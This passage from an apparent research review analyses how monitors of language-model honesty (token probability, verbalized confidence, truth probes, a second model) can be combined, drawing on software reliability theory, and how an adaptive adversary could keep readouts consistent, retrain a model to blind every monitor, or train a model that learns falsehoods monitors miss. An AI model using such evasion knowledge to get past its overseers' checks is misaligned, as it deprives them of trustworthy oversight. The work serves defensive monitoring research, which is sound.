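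A second change can also make tampering look consistent. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's previous reply. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when the researchers also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. The injection removed the mismatch between the text and the activations that had revealed the tampering.

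These experiments test whether a model reports an injection. They do not show how an injection changes the relation between token probability, verbalized confidence and a truth probe, so the disagreement predicted in the table for activations remains largely untested.

### Whether tampering with one readout moves the others

Most of the evidence on the readouts themselves comes from studies that set out to corrupt them. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) found that tampering with the input could make internal readouts rank wrong answers above right ones in 83 of 84 combinations of readout, model and question set, without changing the answers. These main results exclude verbalized confidence and repeated sampling. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025)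 found that tampering could lower a model's average verbalized confidence by up to 30 percent, though it often changed the answers too. Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed that training can alter a language model's token-level uncertainty.

Comparing readouts can be useful even if all of them can fail, because a manipulation can move every readout and still break the relation that normally holds between them. The comparison fails only if the manipulation moves the readouts by amounts that preserve that relation.

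The table shows the share of manipulated answers that the difference score catches, under the same assumptions and the same 1 percent false positive rate as the earlier calculations. The correlation of 0.4 is close to what Kumaran and colleagues measured between token probability and verbalized confidence in large models.

| Change in the first readout | Change in the second readout | Caught at r = 0.4 | Caught at r = 0.9 |
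|---|---|---|---|
| Up 2 standard deviations | Up 2 standard deviations | 1% | 1% |
| Up 3 standard deviations | Up 1 standard deviation | 31% | 98% |
| Up 0.5 standard deviations | No change | 3% | 11% |

Both readouts rise in the first two rows, and their combined rise is the same in each row. Of these two manipulations, the comparison misses only the one that raises both readouts equally. The manipulation in the last row changes only one readout, but the comparison still usually misses it because the resulting gap is small relative to the ordinary scatter.

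The figure of 83 out of 84 does not answer the first question, because the tampering targeted the readouts individually. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested whether tampering aimed at token probability affected a gate that accepts or rejects answers using the model's hidden states, which partly answers it. Depending on the model and question set, 4 to 85 percent of wrong answers went from rejected to accepted, compared with 22 to 89 percent when the tampering targeted the gate itself. Transfer from one readout to another can therefore be strong, but it varies widely. The paper also describes this gate as a combination of individual readouts. If token probability was one of them, some of the transfer would occur because the tampering directly changed one of the gate's inputs.

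The second question remains unanswered. Khanmohammadi and colleagues scored each readout separately, by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. If tampering reverses two readouts' rankings in the same way, the readouts may still agree on every answer, and comparing them would not detect the tampering. If it reverses the rankings by very different amounts, the readouts could disagree widely, but the reported AUROCs might not show it.

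Some of their results suggest that tampering can break the relation. In Gemma 3 12B, tampering aimed at token probability changed the gate's decision on only 4 to 10 percent of wrong answers, which suggests that the two moved by different amounts. In another test, the researchers limited how far the tampering could change the token probabilities, and it still kept on average 62 percent of its effect on one hidden-state probe and 69 percent on another. A comparison might have detected such cases, but the tampering was not designed to keep the readouts consistent.

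A direct test would record every readout for the same answers before and after one manipulation. It would fit a disagreement score to the untouched answers and report how many manipulated answers score above a fixed threshold. It would need to include verbalized confidence and repeated samples, the readouts that need only text.

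## What a variety of monitors adds against an adversary who adapts

An adversary who knows that someone compares readouts must keep them in their usual relation while changing the model's answer, for example to pass off 1913 as the year the Tarnwick Bridge opened. The fourth premise is that they cannot easily do this. A monitor here means any readout or disagreement score with its own alarm threshold. Running several different monitors might make the adversary's task harder, because a manipulation that gets past one may set off another.

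### Three senses of variety

Monitors can differ in what they have access to, how they were trained and which errors they make. A probe reads hidden states, while semantic entropy needs only text. Two probes can learn from different sets of examples, and two monitors can each catch cases that the other misses.

Using several monitors reduces the number of cases they all miss only if they make errors on different cases. Giving them different access or training makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In FAR.AI's hidden-goal test, for example, the activation oracle and the self-report logit had different access but tended to do well and badly on the same organisms. Access also matters because tampering can't change a readout it can't reach, as when a monitor repeats the question without a forged document.

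### How often three monitors miss the same case

Suppose three monitors each miss 20 percent of manipulated answers. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of those answers get past all three. But a shared cause, such as retraining that changed what the model represents as true, might make all three miss the same 10 percent. If each monitor still misses 20 percent overall, it misses about 11 percent of the rest. If those remaining misses are independent, 10.1 percent of manipulated answers get past all three, more than twelve times as many as before, although testing each monitor alone would give the same results in both scenarios.

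The rule for combining the alarms matters too. In this table, each monitor flags 1 percent of honest answers, independently of the others.

| Rule | Manipulated answers caught, independent misses | Manipulated answers caught, shared cause | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| Alarm if any of three fires | 99.2% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Alarm if at least two fire | 89.6% | 86.9% | 0.03% |
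| Alarm only if all three fire | 51.2% | 63.2% | 0.0001% |

The any-fires rule catches the most manipulated answers, but it nearly triples the false alarms. If 100 out of 100,000 answers are manipulated, a single monitor catches 80 of them and raises 999 false alarms. The any-fires rule raises 2,967 false alarms and catches 19 more manipulated answers if the monitors' misses are independent, but only ten more if the misses share a cause.

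The all-fire rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it is the easiest rule for an adversary to beat because a manipulated answer gets through if any one monitor misses it. Under the any-fires rule, the adversary has to fool all three monitors at once. The all-fire rule's very low false alarm rate also depends on the monitors raising false alarms independently. If confident confabulations set off all three, the rule would flag many more honest answers.

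A fairer comparison keeps the total false positive rate at 1 percent, so under the any-fires rule each of the three monitors can flag only about 0.33 percent of honest answers. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, each monitor misses 32 percent of manipulated answers at this stricter threshold. Even if the misses are independent, 3.4 percent of manipulated answers are missed by all three monitors.

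Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested both rules on a small scale, using monitors that detect which person GPT-2 will name as the recipient in sentences about one person giving something to another. One monitor used a feature of the model's activations, and the other was a handwritten parser. On reworded sentences, the activation monitor had a false positive rate of 4 percent. Requiring both monitors to fire reduced this to zero without losing any detections, while the any-fires rule left it at 4 percent. However, the parser was tuned to these sentence forms. When Munigety assumed that it would fail 5 percent of the time in real use, requiring both monitors to fire could detect at most 94 percent of cases, compared with 99 percent for the activation monitor alone at its best threshold.

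### What software reliability theory predicts

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having separate teams each write a version of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why independent failures are unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

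Let θ(x) be the chance that a program written for the task fails on input x. On that input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless all inputs that occur in use are equally hard, the variance is positive and the programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

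Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, uses two identical cooling pumps to explain why a duplicate may add little protection. If one pump fails on start-up, conditions are probably hard on all such pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, all such pumps fail under certain conditions and none fails under any others, so a second pump adds nothing.

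For monitors, the inputs are manipulated answers and a failure is a miss. In the example with a shared cause, the probability of a miss, θ, is 1 for the 10 percent of cases where the monitors are blinded and 0.11 for the rest. Its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 0.071, so any two monitors both miss 11.1 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent if their misses were independent. If one monitor misses a case, another has a 56 percent chance of missing it too.

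The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034 percent of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37 percent, about 110 times as many. Nearly all the failures come from a few rare inputs that most programs get wrong.

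*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version ran on one million random test cases. In 1,255 of those cases, more than one version failed. If the versions had failed independently at the observed rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed.

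About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong result when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three versions were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios were less reliable than some single versions.

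Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to forced diversity, in which the teams must use different methods, such as different programming languages. If θA and θB are the failure chances under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the pair does better than independence predicts. Even with a positive covariance, mixing two methods is on average at least as good as using one of them twice, other things being equal. This result assumes that the system succeeds whenever at least one of its components does. Under a majority vote of three, mixing methods can make the system less reliable.

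This theory gives a reason to combine a probe with a different kind of monitor rather than with a second, similar probe. It does not show that the covariance for any real pair of monitors is negative, or even small. Researchers have to measure it on cases where the truth is known.

### When the adversary chooses the case

The formulas average over inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. When faults are accidental, ordinary use determines these frequencies, but an adversary can choose the inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to systems that detect intruders on computer networks. They recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack, because an average can mislead when attackers control the mix.

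The invented figures below illustrate how much a variety of monitors adds against an adversary who adapts. One monitor is a truth probe, and the other repeats the question without the documents. For each kind of tampering, the two monitors' misses are independent.

| Kind of tampering | Share of past cases | Probe misses | Repeated question misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document | 49% | 40% | 5% | 2% |
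| Altered question | 49% | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Retrained model | 2% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Average over past cases | | 24% | 24% | 3.6% |

On past cases, this pair has a negative covariance and a joint miss rate of 3.6 percent, lower than the 5.7 percent that independence would predict. But an adversary who can retrain the model, and who knows that both monitors are weak against retraining, can use only that method and get past both 81 percent of the time. That figure assumes that the monitors' misses are independent within each kind of tampering. Without that assumption, the joint miss rate for retraining could be as high as the lower of the two monitors' miss rates, which is 90 percent.

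The adversary can also choose a particular manipulation within a kind. A fixed monitor always produces the same output for the same activations or text, so a particular manipulation either always passes or never does. An adversary who can search freely needs only one manipulation that passes every monitor. The average miss rate then matters less than whether such a manipulation exists and how hard it is to find.

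Adding a monitor that does poorly on average can help a lot against an adversary who adapts. Suppose a separate model, which the adversary has not retrained, misses half of the forged documents and altered questions but only 20 percent of retraining cases. On past cases it would miss 49 percent, twice as many as either existing monitor. Yet adding it under the any-fires rule would reduce the joint miss rate for retraining from 81 to 16 percent. Making the probe perfect on forged documents instead would leave that rate at 81 percent.

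Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, meaning that each layer of defence is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. It requires knowing where the existing monitors are weak. A single monitor with no weak spot could also do better than all three. If it missed 10 percent of every kind of tampering, the adversary would have at most a 10 percent chance of going undetected, and only one monitor would produce false alarms.

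### One better monitor or a more varied set

When monitors make correlated errors, the most accurate ones do not always form the best set. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the most accurate models would form the best set if their errors were independent. In one of its examples with correlated errors, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72 percent answers a question correctly, while a group averaging 81 percent fails because nearly all of its members are GPT models that make the same error. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about software, where the best pair of methods may exclude the two that are best individually.

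Conversely, a method may fail on very different inputs from the best method but fail so often that using the best method twice would be safer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. But models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote discards a lone correct answer just as it discards a lone mistaken one. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever any model disagreed would make use of the lone correct model, but it would also raise many false alarms.

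*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, August 2026) compared the two strategies for detecting backdoored code, which passes the visible tests but contains a deliberate flaw that a hidden input exposes. The monitors were 24 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from nine lineages (families that share their original training). Jha asked each model whether a program had a backdoor and based its score on the log-odds of "YES" over "NO". The main test had 172 backdoored and 1,203 honest programs. Jha measured skill as the part of the AUROC where at most 10 percent of honest programs are flagged, scaled so that guessing gives 0.05 and perfect detection gives 1. The models' skill ranged from 0.028 to 0.803.

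More skilled monitors agreed more with the others (rank correlation 0.84). Jha then averaged the scores of each possible pair of monitors and compared the result with the better monitor in the pair. The correlation between two monitors' scores on backdoored programs barely predicted the gain from combining them (rank correlation +0.05). Pairing monitors from different lineages did not produce a detectably larger gain either.

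Jha's explanation is that two monitors can agree either because both recognise the easy-to-spot backdoors or because they make the same errors. Agreement on easy backdoors was associated with smaller gains (−0.25) and agreement in errors with larger gains (+0.26), so the two associations nearly cancelled out. Jha does not interpret them as causal, since both are confounded with the monitors' skill. Weak monitors can also look diverse because they make different errors.

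The last test used one collection of backdoors to select sets of monitors and backdoors written by six other models to evaluate them. No set chosen by weighing skill against low correlation beat the best single monitor, which scored 0.733. The best set of three scored 0.723, and a set of three chosen only for low correlation scored 0.068, close to guessing.

These results qualify earlier work by Koran and colleagues, who found that 94.6 percent of their varied five-monitor groups beat a single call to a larger model at about the same cost. They used one base model for all the monitors and compared each group with a fixed baseline, which is easier to beat than the group's own best member. When Jha used a fixed baseline, combining differently prompted versions of one model improved detection by 52 percent.

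Jha's study has a single author and covers one task. Its monitors differed only in training, since all were given the same code and the same question. Averaging their scores may also have hidden some of the benefit of variety, because it dilutes a strong monitor's score with weaker ones, whereas an any-fires rule would keep the strong monitor's alarm. The backdoors came from an existing dataset, so nobody had adapted them to these monitors. The study is good evidence for improving the best monitor before adding others that read the same material, but it provides much less evidence about adding a monitor with different access to cover a known weakness.

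### A second model as an extra readout

A separate model is an obvious way to get different access, because tampering with one model's weights or activations does not touch another's. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn this into a readout. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the monitor records how improbable the second model finds the answer's tokens:

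cross-model perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log q(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x) ]

Here q is the second model's probability, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for token probability. The result is 1 divided by the token probability that the second model assigns to the answer. The consistent liar assigns its own answer, "1913", a token probability of 0.96, which gives a perplexity of 1.04. If an honest second model gives "19" a probability of 0.9 and "13" only 0.02, the answer's perplexity under that model is 7.5. The method needs one pass through the second model, which doesn't have to generate any text.

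On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, this readout separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The second model didn't have to be much more capable. When Qwen 7B checked answers by OLMo 7B, the AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.503 for OLMo's own entropy. On trivia questions with supporting text, the advantage sometimes disappeared. For Llama 3 8B's answers, Llama's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, and Qwen 7B's had 0.772.

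High cross-model perplexity suggests that an answer is wrong but doesn't show that the first model lied, because the second model may have learned the bridge's opening year when the first had not. It is therefore better for detecting tampering that makes answers wrong than for establishing what the first model believed.

#### When the second model's errors are independent

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. A stronger second model may therefore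 make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them with a strong first model.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same models. It cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half the amount expected from independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since two forecasters who both give an event a 50 percent chance make identical errors however they reached that figure.

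Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much different families help. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[ p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ]

With one type of truth probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The covariance formula shows why the benefit is small. If both error rates are 20 percent, the same drop in ρ reduces joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering both error rates to 15 percent while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8 percent.

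Reading activations instead of text didn't make the errors more independent either. The probes' errors had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' written verdicts. Probes lowered joint acceptance from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, but only because they were more accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They give both models two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "The bridge opened before 1920" and "The bridge opened in 1920 or later". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right, so it would miss tampering that makes both models consistently wrong.

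Independence also depends on what the second model reads. If it reads the same forged history of the bridge, it may assign "1913" as high a probability as the first model does. A monitor can avoid this by giving the second model only the question and the answer, but the monitor then can't detect when a genuine document has corrected an outdated belief.

### What the adversary can observe and optimise against

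How much protection a set of monitors gives depends on what the adversary can observe and optimise against. Someone who sees every monitor's score can keep adjusting a manipulation until all the scores look normal. Someone who learns only whether an answer was blocked has less information, and someone who gets no feedback has to guess. Even a monitor that the adversary never sees can fail, because manipulation aimed at one readout may transfer to another. The degree of transfer varied widely in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests.

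Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar contrast for servers. Each extra server adds to an attacker's work if it has a separate password to guess, but adds little if all the servers contain the same software flaw. Monitors with separate weaknesses are like the servers with separate passwords, and the errors that similar models share are like the common flaw.

Keeping a monitor secret helps only while it stays secret. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, 2008) describes a defence that needs no secrets. Several variants of a program process the same input, and they are designed so that no single input can compromise them all. The guarantee covers only the classes of attack the variants were designed for. Nobody has shown a comparable guarantee for a language model's readouts, and one change to the model's weights can affect every readout.

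The adversary can also be the model itself. If developers train a model to avoid a monitor's alarms, they may reward honest behaviour, but they may also reward falsehoods that the monitor misses. The model has less opportunity to adapt to a monitor that developers keep out of training, although what it learns about one monitor may carry over to similar ones.

None of the experiments described above on combining monitors included an adversary who adapted to all the monitors, so the fourth premise has little direct support. It is plausible where the adversary cannot reach or observe some of the monitors, but there is no good reason to assume it holds where the adversary can observe and optimise against all of them.
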